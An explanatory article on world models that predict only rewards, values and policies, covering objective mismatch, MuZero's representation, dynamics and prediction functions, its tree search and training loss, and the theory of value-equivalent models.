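# World models that predict only rewards and values

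## What is a world model, and why would one leave out observations?

A world model is a learned function that predicts what follows from an agent's action. An agent is anything that repeatedly takes in observations, acts, and receives a numerical score for how things went, such as a program that plays a video game or the controller of a robot arm. With a world model, the agent can simulate several actions, compare the predicted results and carry out only the best, instead of having to take each action to find out where it leads.

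*World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to an early design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a controller worked alongside a module that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. In 2018 David Ha and Schmidhuber showed that an agent could learn to act entirely inside simulations produced by its own network. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts six kinds of system that now go by the name, including video generators, and distinguishes two senses of the term. In the broad sense, a world model is any model that predicts or generates future states of the world. In the narrow sense, it has to support reasoning about what would happen if the agent took a given action and how good that would be.

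A world model in the narrow sense need not predict images. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) points out that any model keeps some properties of its subject and drops the rest; a model of the atmosphere keeps what matters for the forecast. Even so, most researchers who build world models train them to predict the environment as accurately as possible, often down to the next camera image or screen. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, is the best-known exception. Its model predicts rewards, values and likely moves, but not what the board or screen will look like.

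### States, rewards and values

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. At each step, the agent takes an action in the environment's current state, then receives a numerical reward, and the environment moves to a new state. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent seeks a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time, with later rewards counting for less. A reward that arrives *k* steps from now is multiplied by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. The value of a state under a policy is the expected sum of discounted future rewards from that state.

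Take a cleaning robot that stands one step from its charger. It can go or wait. Going earns 10 and ends the episode; waiting earns nothing and leaves the robot where it was. Let γ be 0.9. If the policy is always to go, the state has a value of 10. Now suppose the robot tosses a fair coin at every step. Half the time it collects 10 at once, and half the time it finds itself in the same spot one step later, so the value *v* satisfies

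v = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.9 × v,

which gives about 9.09. The robot, the charger and the rewards are the same in both cases. Only the policy differs, and the value changes with it.

That equation has *v* on both sides. The Bellman update turns it into a procedure: put a guess into the right-hand side and take the result as the next guess. Starting from 0, the coin-tossing robot's value goes to 5, then 7.25, then 8.26, then 8.72, and creeps up towards 9.09. In general form the update is

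v(s) ← E[ r(s, A) + γ · v(S′) ],

where *s* is the current state, *A* an action drawn from the policy, *r* the expected immediate reward, *S′* the next state and E the average over everything that chance decides. In words: the new estimate of a state's value is the expected immediate reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, recall the standard result that repeating the update leads to the policy's true value from any starting guess. To find the best achievable value instead, one replaces the average over the policy's actions with the maximum over all actions. For the robot that gives 10.

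Nothing in the formula refers to what a state looks like. The next state enters only through *v*(*S′*), a single number.

### Learning values directly, or learning a model

To compute the average in the Bellman update, an agent must know the rewards and the probabilities of the next states, but in a new environment it knows neither. There are two ways to solve this problem.

A model-free agent learns from experience alone. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) calls the simplest version temporal difference learning. The agent takes one real step, then moves its estimate a small fraction of the way towards the value that step suggested. If the robot's current estimate is 5 and the fraction is 0.1, a step that reaches the charger raises the estimate to 5.5, and a step spent waiting lowers it to 4.95. Over many steps, these adjustments average out to the right value. The agent keeps only a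 running estimate of how well things tend to go, and never represents where an action leads.

A model-based agent learns approximations of the rewards and of the transitions between states, and uses them to compute the update. It can do this in the background, by improving its policy with simulated experience, or when it chooses an action, by looking ahead through possible sequences of actions. The main attraction is that the agent may need fewer interactions with the environment. Murphy notes that model-free methods may need a great many before they find a good policy, which is a serious problem when each one wears out a real robot. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) adds that an agent with a model can plan for changing goals, and that its designers can inspect the model to see why it chose as it did. Both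 of these further benefits depend on what the model contains.

The two approaches mix freely. MuZero, for one, learns values and a model together.

### Training a model for accuracy

The usual way to train a model does not depend on how the agent will use it. The designer collects records of a state, an action and the state that followed, then adjusts the model to maximise the probability it assigns to the next states that occurred, which is called maximum likelihood estimation. When the model outputs an image, designers often minimise the squared difference between predicted and actual pixels instead.

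There is a mathematical reason to expect this to work. Wei and colleagues cite a version of the simulation lemma, which limits how far a policy's expected return in the model can stray from its return in the real environment. The limit is the sum of two terms. One is

√2 · γ · R / (1 − γ)² × √ε,

where *R* is the largest possible reward and ε is the model's average prediction error on the training data. The other grows with the distance between the policy under evaluation and the behaviour policy, meaning the policy that collected those data. If both distances shrink to zero, the error in the return does too. A perfect model is good enough for planning of any kind.

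The lemma is much less useful for imperfect models. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, so the maximum return is 100. If ε is 0.0001, the first term alone is about 140, and the lemma rules out nothing. (If γ is 0.9, the same ε gives about 1.3 against a maximum return of 10, so the lemma is of some use.) Wei and colleagues raise two further difficulties. In a complex environment, a model of limited size may keep some error however much data it is trained on. Keeping the policy close to the behaviour policy is also counterproductive, since the goal is usually to improve on the behaviour policy quickly.

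A model with limited capacity can't predict everything accurately, and the training objective determines what it predicts well. Murphy's example is a model that spends its capacity on background pixels and neglects small moving objects, because the background contributes more to the error. Imagine a game on a screen of 100 by 100 pixels, in which the player moves a paddle to catch a ball. The ball covers 4 pixels, the paddle a few dozen, and an animated background of drifting clouds the remaining 9,900 or so. Brightness runs from 0 to 1. A model that predicts only the clouds' average brightness makes a squared error of, say, 0.01 on each background pixel, or 99 in total. A model that captures some of the drift might reduce this to 0.008 per pixel, or about 79 in total, which is an improvement of 20. Putting the ball in entirely the wrong place adds at most 8 to the error, 4 for the pixels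 where the ball should be and 4 for the pixels where the model drew it. So if the model has room for the clouds or the ball but not both, training for accuracy favors the clouds, which gives a lower error but makes the model useless for playing.

Grimm and colleagues prove more generally that even when an agent can represent a model that is exactly right for its planning purposes, maximum likelihood may select a different one.

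### Objective mismatch

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named the problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. Training maximises the likelihood of the next state, but the agent's goal is reward, and improving one need not improve the other. They gathered 1,000 models of cartpole, a task in which a moving cart balances a pole, and 2,400 models of half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. They then plotted each model's likelihood against the reward that the agent earned by planning with it. The agent tended to earn more with models that had higher likelihood on data from expert runs, but there was no clear trend when likelihood was measured on data spread over the whole range of states.

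They also searched for changes to a model that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. They started with a cartpole model that gave a reward of 176 when used for planning, close to expert level, and altered only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters. The reward fell to 98 and the likelihood rose slightly. Two models can therefore look equally good by likelihood, the usual measure, while one is far worse for planning. This was a single model altered to produce that result, so it doesn't indicate how often ordinary training causes this problem.

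A planner searches for the actions with the highest predicted reward, so it tends to choose actions whose reward the model overestimates. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, observe that an agent may seek out the few states where an otherwise accurate model is wrong. Conversely, a poor model does no harm if the agent never visits the states where it is wrong.

Even when a world model doesn't predict pixels, more accurate predictions may not improve its planning. Some recent models predict only the next latent state, the vector of numbers the model uses to represent a situation. Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, tested a model of this type, trained without any reward signal. In a navigation task, further training cut its one-step prediction error by 93%, but planning success changed by −0.7 percentage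 points, with an uncertainty interval from −4.2 to +3.1. In a block-pushing task, error fell by only 40%, while planning success rose by 4.9 points. Nearly all of that gain came in the first of five extra passes through the data. Over the fifteen checkpoints saved after that, prediction error and planning success had a correlation of −0.01. The study is small, and it estimates that a single evaluation cannot resolve differences below 4 to 7 points, so it could have missed modest benefits. But *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) reports a similar result on the block-pushing task, where training runs with prediction losses within 8% of one another had success rates from 78% to 92%.

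*Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) corrupts the targets that an agent learns to predict. If accurate prediction improved the agent's actions, bad targets should make both its predictions and its actions worse. Across three benchmarks, better prediction could not explain all of the improvement in task performance.

Accuracy can still be useful. On a control task in which a joint fails, *ε-WM* (2026) compared several models under the same planning method, and the most accurate one also earned the highest average return. Cheung and He's first extra pass improved both prediction and planning. A plausible reading is that improving accuracy helps as long as the model is still wrong about things that decide the task, and that the likelihood doesn't show when it stops helping.

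A model trained on prediction without reward may also lose information needed for control, for reasons that have little to do with capacity. For example, a driver needs to know the colour of a traffic light that changes at random, even though the model cannot predict it and the car cannot influence it. In small synthetic environments, *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (2026) found that training on prediction alone could lose such features, and that adding a little reward signal prevented this. The images were at most 32 by 32 pixels, and the finding has not been tested on large models.

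One repair, from Lambert and colleagues, gives more weight in training to states near the best trajectory. This helped the cartpole agent learn from less data, but it required knowing that trajectory beforehand. Wei and colleagues sort 46 papers into four kinds of remedy, the most common of which trains the model to get values right. Grimm and colleagues give the rationale for this approach, which is that models should be distinguished only by the policies and functions the agent will actually use them with. The Bellman update needs a reward and the value of the next state, so the model should predict those. In the game with the clouds, this training doesn't penalize a model for leaving out the background, because the clouds never change the score, but it heavily penalizes losing track of the ball.

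Such a model leaves out the clouds, and perhaps much more. Is it still an inner world in which the agent tries out its actions, or only an indirect way of computing scores? And how much can someone learn about the agent's surroundings by examining the model, if training never required it to keep anything that didn't affect reward?

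## How does MuZero plan without predicting what it will see?

MuZero grew out of four neural networks published in 2016 and 2017. Each contained a small model of its environment. The designers judged this model in training by the network's actions, rewards or values, and hardly ever by whether its intermediate steps resembled the environment.

### Four earlier networks

Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Value Iteration Networks*, built the Bellman update into the layers of an image-processing network. The input is a grid map with obstacles and a goal. The first layers turn the map into a reward for every cell. For each possible move from each cell, the next layer adds the reward to the discounted value of the cells nearby. It then keeps the highest total as the cell's new value. Repeating that layer spreads value outwards from the goal. On new maps of 28 by 28 cells, the network reached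 the goal without hitting an obstacle 97% of the time, compared with 74% for an ordinary network without planning layers.

This network's model of the grid was wrong. It used the same movement rule in every cell, so obstacles could not block the way. The network compensated by learning a large negative reward for obstacle cells, which made the best path in the model go around them, as it did in the real grid. Tamar and colleagues trained the network mostly on demonstrations of the best moves, so the training signal came from actions rather than values.

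Training through values came with Silver, van Hasselt and colleagues (2016), in *The Predictron*. A predictron takes no actions. It only estimates how much reward will follow if things run their course. It starts from a latent state and applies its model several times, and each application yields a reward, a discount factor and a new latent state. After three steps the estimate is

g = r₁ + γ₁ · (r₂ + γ₂ · (r₃ + γ₃ · v₃)),

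where *v₃* is the value that the network assigns to the last latent state. Training pushes *g* towards the return that followed in the real environment. The separate rewards and discounts can be anything, as long as they add up correctly, and an internal step need not last as long as a real one. Silver and colleagues trained a predictron to mark the path that a simple fixed policy would take through a maze. It assembled the path piece by piece from the starting point, often adding several real moves in one internal step, although in training it had seen only finished paths.

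To choose between actions, an agent needs a model that predicts where each one leads. *Value Prediction Network* (Oh, Singh and Lee, 2017) therefore ties each step of its model to an action the agent could take. Given a latent state and an action, the network predicts the reward, the next latent state and that state's value. The paper compares it with a network that plans in the same way but predicts the next screen, using a small game in which the agent has 20 steps to collect as many goals as it can. When the game was predictable, the two did equally well, with average rewards of 9.29 and 9.30. When goals moved and actions repeated themselves at random, the value-predicting network averaged 8.11 and the screen-predicting one 7.55, slightly less than the 7.58 from always heading for the nearest goal.

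Oh and colleagues have a good explanation for the gap. If a goal is equally likely to move left or right, the prediction with the smallest squared error is a screen with a faint goal on each side. That screen never occurs, and its value is not the average of the two real screens' values. A network that predicts values directly can learn that average without predicting the blurred screen. The result depends on the model used for comparison, though, because a model that predicted one definite screen at a time would not have produced the blur.

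The same network also beat a model-free agent called DQN in seven of nine Atari video games, a standard test in the field. This result is less reliable because, as Farquhar, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2017) point out in *TreeQN and ATreeC*, Oh and colleagues averaged their best five runs out of an unspecified number. Farquhar and colleagues' version of DQN, averaged over exactly five runs, outscored the value prediction network in six of the nine games.

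TreeQN makes the whole search tree part of the network, so training adjusts the model for exactly the search the agent will use. In tests on one Atari game, Seaquest, adding a training objective that compared predicted rewards with real ones improved the score, but adding one that compared each predicted latent state with the network's encoding of the state the agent actually reached did not help. The trees were hard to interpret as plans because the agent often didn't take the actions on the branches it had scored highest.

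### MuZero's three functions

MuZero's direct ancestor was AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess). AlphaZero searched through possible moves with the help of a perfect simulator of the rules. In Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, a learned model takes the simulator's place. It consists of three functions, all of them neural networks:

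s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

The representation function *h* turns the observations up to the current time step *t* into a latent state *s⁰*. In Go it receives the last 8 board positions. In chess it receives the last 100, because a draw can depend on moves made long before. In Atari it receives the last 32 screens and the last 32 actions.

The dynamics function *g* takes a latent state and an action that the agent might take, and returns a predicted reward and the next latent state. The raised *k* counts simulated steps, so *s³* stands for the situation after three imagined actions. This function is deterministic, which means that the same latent state and action always lead to the same result. (A later version, Stochastic MuZero, added chance.)

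The prediction function *f* takes a latent state and returns a value *v* and a policy *p*. *MuZero Intuition* (Schrittwieser, 2020) compares the policy to a human player's first guess at a good move after a quick glance at the board.

To look three moves ahead, MuZero applies *h* once, *g* three times, and *f* to each latent state. After applying *h*, it neither uses nor predicts a board or screen.

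MuZero predicts a policy as well as rewards and values, although descriptions of it often leave out the policy. Its search relies heavily on the policy, which the value prediction network did not predict. In Go, chess and shogi, MuZero's model predicts only values and policies, because these games are scored only at the end. Predicting a policy also requires more information in the latent state than predicting a value, which is a single number. A policy for Go has a probability for each of the 361 points on the board and one more for passing, so to get them right, the latent state presumably has to carry some information about where the stones are.

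In Go, MuZero's latent state consists of 256 planes of 19 by 19 numbers, or 92,416 numbers in all, far more than are needed to record a board position. In Atari, it has 9,216 numbers, about 1% as many as the 32 screens it summarises. The board games show that a model that doesn't predict observations need not compress them either. MuZero's designers never specify what the latent state should contain.

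### Growing the search tree

Before every real move, MuZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search. The root of the tree is the latent state that *h* computes from the real observations. The other nodes are latent states that *g* predicts, and the connections between nodes are actions. For each action at each node, the search records how often it has tried the action, the average value *Q* of what followed, and the policy prior *P*, which is the probability that *f* gave the action when the search first reached the node.

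The search consists of many short simulations, 800 per move in the board games and 50 in Atari. Each one starts at the root and moves down the tree by choosing, at every node, the action with the highest score:

score = Q + c · P · √(total visits) / (1 + visits)

Here "visits" counts the simulations that have tried this action, and "total visits" counts those that have tried any action from the same node. The first term is larger for actions that have turned out well so far. The second is larger for actions with a high prior, and shrinks as the search tries them more often.

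Suppose that a node has had 9 visits and offers two actions, and that c is 1.25. Action A has an average value of 0.50, a prior of 0.7 and 6 visits. Action B has an average value of 0.60, a prior of 0.3 and 3 visits. The square root of 9 is 3, so the scores are

A: 0.50 + 1.25 × 0.7 × 3 / 7 = 0.875

B: 0.60 + 1.25 × 0.3 × 3 / 4 ≈ 0.881

The search tries B, although A's prior is more than twice as high. If this simulation returns an estimate of only 0.40, B's average falls to (3 × 0.60 + 0.40) / 4 = 0.55, and its visit count rises to 4. At the next visit to this node, A scores about 0.895 and B about 0.787, so the search returns to A, whereas a few good results would have kept it on B.

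In MuZero, *c* grows slowly with the number of visits, from 1.25 at the start to about 1.29 after 800. Atari scores are a bigger complication because they can be of any size, from a maximum of 21 in Pong to over a million in Atlantis, while the priors always lie between 0 and 1. MuZero therefore rescales the values so that the lowest value found in the tree so far becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.

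Eventually a simulation selects an action that the search has not tried from that node. MuZero then applies *g* once to get the reward and the new latent state, applies *f* to get that state's value and policy, and adds the state to the tree, which ends the simulation. MuZero relies on the predicted value, whereas older Go programs played random moves from there to the end of the game to see who won.

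The search then uses the new value to update each action back up the path. For each action, it adds the discounted predicted rewards that came after it to the discounted value of the new state, and averages the total into *Q*. This is the Bellman update from the previous section, extended over several steps. The rewards and values all come from the network, because the search has no contact with the environment below the root.

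### Illegal moves and finished games

AlphaZero's simulator also removed illegal moves at every node of the tree. When a simulation reached the end of the game, the simulator stopped it and supplied the true result. MuZero has to plan without either function.

At the root of the search tree, MuZero can get a list of legal moves from the environment, and it rules out all others. Deeper in the tree, it has no real position to check, so it rules out no moves. It still seldom tries illegal ones, because the network soon learns to assign a prior close to zero to moves that never occur in the games it trains on, which makes the second term of their score close to zero as well. But nothing prevents the search from trying an illegal move, and if it does, the dynamics function *g* returns a next latent state as it would for any other move.

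The published version of MuZero uses a list of legal moves at the root of its search, and its designers also gave it a fixed list of all conceivable moves. Schrittwieser writes, in a reply to a reader of *MuZero Intuition*, that the program can work without the list of legal moves, in which case it learns that illegal moves lead to low values. The frequent claim that MuZero plays without knowing the rules is therefore true of the search below the root, but slightly too strong for the program as a whole.

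MuZero's search does not treat the end of a game specially, so if a line of simulated chess moves reaches checkmate, the search may continue past it. To keep this harmless, Schrittwieser and colleagues treat the end of a game during training as a state that never changes again. The network should then learn to predict the same result whatever moves follow. AlphaZero used the exact outcome at such a point, whereas MuZero uses an estimate that should be close to it.

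### Choosing a real action

When the simulations are finished, MuZero picks its real action by how often the search tried each action at the root, rather than by highest average value. Visit counts are harder to distort than averages. One overoptimistic prediction can give a rarely tried action a high average, but an action gets many visits only if it keeps doing well.

The agent can simply take the action with the most visits, or it can draw one at random, with probabilities proportional to

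visits^(1/T).

The temperature *T* controls how much the agent explores. If 30 of 50 simulations in an Atari game try one action and the other 20 try a second, the agent takes the first action 60% of the time when *T* is 1, 69% when it is 0.5, and 84% when it is 0.25. Schrittwieser and colleagues used these three temperatures in that order for Atari, so that the agent explored widely at first and later mostly took the action the search had tried most.

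MuZero uses a new observation at every real step, although it never predicts one. After each real action, it encodes the new observation with *h* and starts another search from the resulting latent state. Errors that built up in the previously predicted latent states do not carry over, because the new root comes from the actual observation.

### Training over several steps

MuZero learns from its own play. It stores each game with the observations, actions and rewards, along with the results of the search at every move. For training, the program picks a moment *t* in a stored game and encodes the observations up to that point. It then unrolls the model for five steps, feeding *g* the five actions that the agent really took next. The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, compares the predictions at each step with what the stored game contains for that moment:

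loss = Σₖ [ reward error(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ) + value error(zₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ) + policy error(πₜ₊ₖ, pᵏ) ] + λ‖θ‖²

The sum runs from *k* = 0, the encoded present, to *k* = 5. There is no reward to predict at *k* = 0 because the program has not yet simulated an action. The last term is a small penalty on large parameters, a common way to keep a network from fitting its training data too closely. Training adjusts all three functions together, so an error in the value predicted at step 5 can change both the dynamics function, which the program has applied five times by then, and the representation function, which supplied the starting point.

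The reward target *u* is the reward that the agent received.

The value target *z* is different in board games and Atari. In a board game it is the final result: a win, a draw or a loss. An Atari game can run for half an hour, so there the target combines the next ten real rewards with the value that the search estimated ten steps later. Suppose that the agent received one point on the third of those steps and nothing on the others, and that the later search put the value at 20. With the discount factor of 0.997 that MuZero uses in Atari, the target is

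0.997² × 1 + 0.997¹⁰ × 20 ≈ 20.4.

The policy target *π* is the distribution of visits across actions in the search at that move. If the search spent 60% of its simulations on one action, the network should learn to give that action a probability of 0.6 before any search.

The network supplies the priors and values for the search, then learns from the search's results. When a reader objected that this seemed circular, Schrittwieser answered that a search combines many value estimates, so it arrives at a better policy than the network's first guess. The network learns to predict this better policy directly, and the next search starts from the improved prediction. Real rewards and results keep the network's predictions from drifting away from what actually happens.

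### What the loss leaves open

Two comparisons are missing from the loss. It never turns a latent state back into a board or screen to compare it with a real one. Nor does it compare the latent state that the model predicts for step *k* with the one that *h* would compute from the real observation at that step, which is the comparison that Farquhar and colleagues had tried without success. (EfficientZero, a later descendant of MuZero, brought it back.)

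After a move in chess, MuZero can compute two latent states for the same position, one by applying *g* to the previous latent state and the other by encoding the new board. Training pushes them towards the same values and policies, but they can be quite different as lists of numbers. Even the order of the 256 planes in a latent state is arbitrary. Shuffling the planes in the same way in every latent state, and rearranging the inputs of *f* and *g* to match, would not change any prediction or the loss.

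Later observations influence the predicted states only indirectly, through the training targets. The policy target for the third step comes from the visit counts of a search that started from the real observation at that step. If a capture on the second step makes a different reply attractive, the visit counts will reflect it, and the model is trained to predict the change. Details that don't affect rewards, values or the choice of moves, like the drifting clouds in the earlier example, don't affect any target.

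Schrittwieser and colleagues present this freedom as an advantage, writing that the agent can "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics" that make its planning most accurate. Similarly, the planning network of Tamar and colleagues replaced solid obstacles with penalties for entering them. The idea has some theoretical support. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) cites a proof by Grimm and colleagues that connects a simplified form of MuZero's loss to value equivalence, a formal condition for a model to be good enough for planning. But the freedom has limits in practice, because the loss covers only action sequences that the agent took, while the search also applies the model to sequences that it never tried.

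### The original results

The preprint came out in November 2019. *Nature* published the final version in December 2020, when *MuZero* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2020) introduced the work to a wider public on DeepMind's website.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and was slightly stronger in Go, even though it used a smaller network for each position in the search tree. For each board game, DeepMind used 1,000 of Google's specialised AI chips to generate games and another 16 to train the network.

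For Atari, researchers usually convert scores to a scale on which random play is 0% and a human tester's score is 100%. Across 57 games, MuZero had a median of 2,041% and a mean of 4,999%. The best previous agent, the model-free R2D2, had 1,921% and 4,025%, and MuZero beat it in 42 of the games. But MuZero did worse than the human tester in six games, and it scored no points in Montezuma's Revenge.

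| Agent | Frames of play | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 37.5 billion | 1,920.6% | 4,024.9% |
| MuZero | 20.0 billion | 2,041.1% | 4,999.2% |
| LASER | 200 million | 431% | not reported |
| MuZero Reanalyze | 200 million | 731.1% | 2,168.9% |

Twenty billion frames is more than ten years of continuous play. A variant called MuZero Reanalyze uses only 200 million, or about 39 days, by reusing its old games. It reruns the search at each stored position with the latest version of the network, which yields better policy and value targets from the same data. Its median score was well above the 431% of LASER, the best model-free agent trained on the same amount of play.

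These were record results in 2019, but a few smaller experiments in the same paper are more informative about how such a model works. In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave the trained program up to 10 seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as in training. Its playing strength kept pace with AlphaZero's, even though AlphaZero searched with the true rules. The learned model was therefore good enough for much larger searches than those used in training, at least in a game with fixed rules and no chance events.

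In Atari, longer searches helped only a little, and the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations. MuZero played well even with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy prior. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the model is less accurate in Atari than in Go, and that by the end of training the policy has learned most of what the search could add. Both explanations could be true, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

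A network the same size as MuZero's, trained on Ms. Pac-Man with an ordinary model-free method and no search, learned more slowly than MuZero and ended with a much lower score. Because this version both changed the training targets and removed the search, the comparison supports MuZero's method as a whole, not the learned model in particular. In another experiment on the same game, MuZero did better with more simulations per move during training, but it learned to play effectively with only six, too few to try all eight of the game's actions.

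## When are two models equivalent for planning?

MuZero's latent states can represent anything, as long as the model's predictions are accurate. The theory of when this is safe began two years before MuZero, with a proposal for a different training loss.

### Value-aware model learning

Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski (2017), in *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, called training for likelihood "an overkill", because it takes no account of the decision problem or of the algorithm that will use the model. Since a Bellman update uses only the average value of the next states, their loss measures a model's error at state *s* and action *a* by how far it shifts that average:

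error(s, a) = | Σ p(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) − Σ p̃(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) |

Here *p* is the true probability of reaching the next state *s′*, *p̃* is the model's probability, *V* is a value function, and both sums run over all next states. The method is called value-aware model learning.

The loss depends on the value function *V*, but the agent is learning the model in order to find *V*. *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this the loss's main problem. Farahmand and his co-authors got around it by scoring the model, at each state and action, on whichever function in a class of candidates gives the largest error. As *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the loss then penalises the largest mistake relevant to control that the model could cause at that point.

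Asadi, Cater and colleagues (2018) showed in *Equivalence Between Wasserstein and Value-Aware Loss for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that minimising the value-aware loss over Lipschitz functions is equivalent to minimising the Wasserstein metric. Lipschitz functions cannot change faster than a fixed rate from state to state. The Wasserstein metric measures the least movement needed to turn one probability distribution into another, where movement is the amount of probability moved times the distance. The error is small if the model puts a ball one pixel from its true position and large if it puts the ball fifty pixels away. The Lipschitz class is so broad that it includes many functions unrelated to the rewards, so the loss reflects value only if the distance between states does. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* therefore pairs the loss with a distance based on value.

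Farahmand (2018), in *Iterative Value-Aware Model Learning*, replaced the worst case, which can be hard to optimise, with the agent's current value estimate. The agent fits the model to this estimate, uses the model to improve the estimate, and repeats. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) notes that if the loss reaches zero, the model can replace the environment in computing the Bellman update. But this holds only for the value function used in training. The update produces a new value function, for which the same model may be wrong, so the agent has to keep refitting the model.

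Farahmand expects the approach to matter most when the agent cannot represent the true model. When it can, and data are plentiful, maximum likelihood should find that model anyway.

### The definition of value equivalence

Grimm and colleagues turned from how to train a model to which models are good enough. By a model they mean a set of predicted rewards together with a set of predicted transition probabilities. One first chooses a set of policies and a set of functions, where a function is any assignment of a number to every state. Two models are value equivalent for these sets if

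T_π v = T̃_π v for every chosen policy π and every chosen function v.

*T_π v* is the result of one Bellman update of *v* under the policy π using one model, usually the real environment, and *T̃_π v* is the result using the other.

Suppose that an action earns no immediate reward, that γ is 0.9, and that the action always leads to state *c*. The model never predicts *c*. It predicts state *a* or state *b*, each with a probability of one half. Let the function *v* be 0 at *a*, 1 at *b* and 0.5 at *c*. The updates are

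environment: 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45

model: 0 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.45.

For *v*, then, the model is equivalent to the environment at this step, although its prediction is wrong every time. Now add a function *w* that is 1 at *c* and 0 everywhere else:

environment: 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

model: 0 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0) = 0.

The equivalence is lost.

Other models also agree with the truth on *v*. Let *p_a*, *p_b* and *p_c* be the predicted probabilities of the three states. Agreement on *v* requires that *p_b* + 0.5 *p_c* = 0.5, and since the probabilities add up to 1, this means that *p_a* = *p_b*. For example, a model may assign 50% each to *a* and *b*, or 30% each and 40% to *c*, or 10% each and 80% to *c*. These models form a line with the truth, 100% for *c*, at one end. Agreement on *w* requires that *p_c* = 1, which only the truth satisfies.

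### Why the set of equivalent models shrinks

Each combination of a policy, a function and a state gives one such equation. Adding policies or functions to the sets adds equations, so the set of equivalent models can only shrink or stay the same. The true model satisfies all the equations. Grimm and colleagues show that if the sets contain every policy and every function, only the true model is left, or no model at all if the agent's network cannot represent the true one.

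Adding a function or policy does not always make a difference. If *v* and *w* are already in the set, adding 2*v* + 3*w* changes nothing, because the Bellman update averages over next states, and the average of 2*v* + 3*w* follows from the averages of *v* and *w*. Similarly, the update for a mixed policy in each state is a weighted average of the updates for the separate actions. One policy per action, each always taking that action, is therefore enough to cover every possible policy.

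What counts is thus the number of independent members. For an environment with |S| states and |A| actions whose rewards the agent already knows, suppose that the sets contain *m* independent policies and *k* independent functions. The remaining transition models then form a space whose dimension, the number of quantities that can still vary freely, is at most

|S| · ( |S| · |A| − m · k ).

One of the test environments in the paper has 68 states and 4 actions. A transition model for it has 67 × 68 × 4 = 18,224 free numbers, because the 68 next-state probabilities for each state and action must sum to 1. With 4 policies and 10 functions, the bound is 68 × (272 − 40) = 15,776. With 4 policies and 68 functions, it is 0 and only the true model remains. With a single policy, the bound is still 13,872 even with 68 functions, because one policy is not enough to determine what all four actions do.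 The formula multiplies the number of policies by the number of functions, so each new function lowers the bound by 272 with four policies but by only 68 with one.

The actual number can be lower than this upper bound because the proof doesn't use the fact that probabilities add up to 1. In the example with *a*, *b* and *c*, the formula allows two free numbers after *v*, but the calculation above gives one.

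### Choosing policies and functions

For an agent to use a simpler model than the true one, the sets must be small but still cover whatever planning will use. Grimm and colleagues describe two ways to find such sets.

Two models can be equivalent for planning because of the structure of the problem. In an environment with three states, suppose that arriving in state 1 always earns 1 and that states 2 and 3 both lead straight back to state 1, whatever the agent does. One Bellman update makes the values of states 2 and 3 equal, and later updates keep them equal. To plan from state 1, the agent therefore needs to know only the probability of staying there, not how the remaining probability is split between states 2 and 3.

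This environment also gives a small, complete example in which fitting the model by maximum likelihood leads the agent to choose the wrong action. The agent has two actions, A and B. Its model must give states 1 and 3 the same probability, so it cannot represent all probabilities. The table shows the probability of each next state when the agent starts in state 1.

| | Action A: states 1, 2, 3 | Action B: states 1, 2, 3 | Better action |
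|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 0.6, 0.4, 0.0 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | A |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | B |
| Value equivalence | 0.5, 0.0, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | A |

The maximum-likelihood model matches the true probability of state 2 for both actions, but must split the remaining probability evenly. For A, this halves the probability of staying in state 1. The value-equivalent model is as close as possible to the true probability of staying in state 1, but is badly wrong about states 2 and 3. With γ at 0.9, state 1 has a value of about 7.06 for an agent that always takes A there, and about 6.10 for one that always takes B. No exactly equivalent model exists here, so the value-equivalent model's advantage doesn't depend on finding one.

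The other way relies on limits in which value functions the agent can represent. If an agent computes values as a weighted sum of fixed features of the state, it is enough to use those features as the functions, since every value function the agent can represent is a combination of them. If such an agent groups states into clusters and gives each cluster a single value, the model only has to predict the next cluster.

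### Tests against maximum likelihood

Grimm and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on three small tasks. Four Rooms, the environment with 68 states, is a grid divided by walls. The agent moves in its chosen direction 90% of the time and in a random other direction otherwise, and it earns a reward of 1 for reaching the top right corner. In Catch, which has 250 states, the agent moves a paddle to intercept a falling ball. Cart-pole is the balancing task from the experiments on objective mismatch, with a reward that is highest when the pole is upright.

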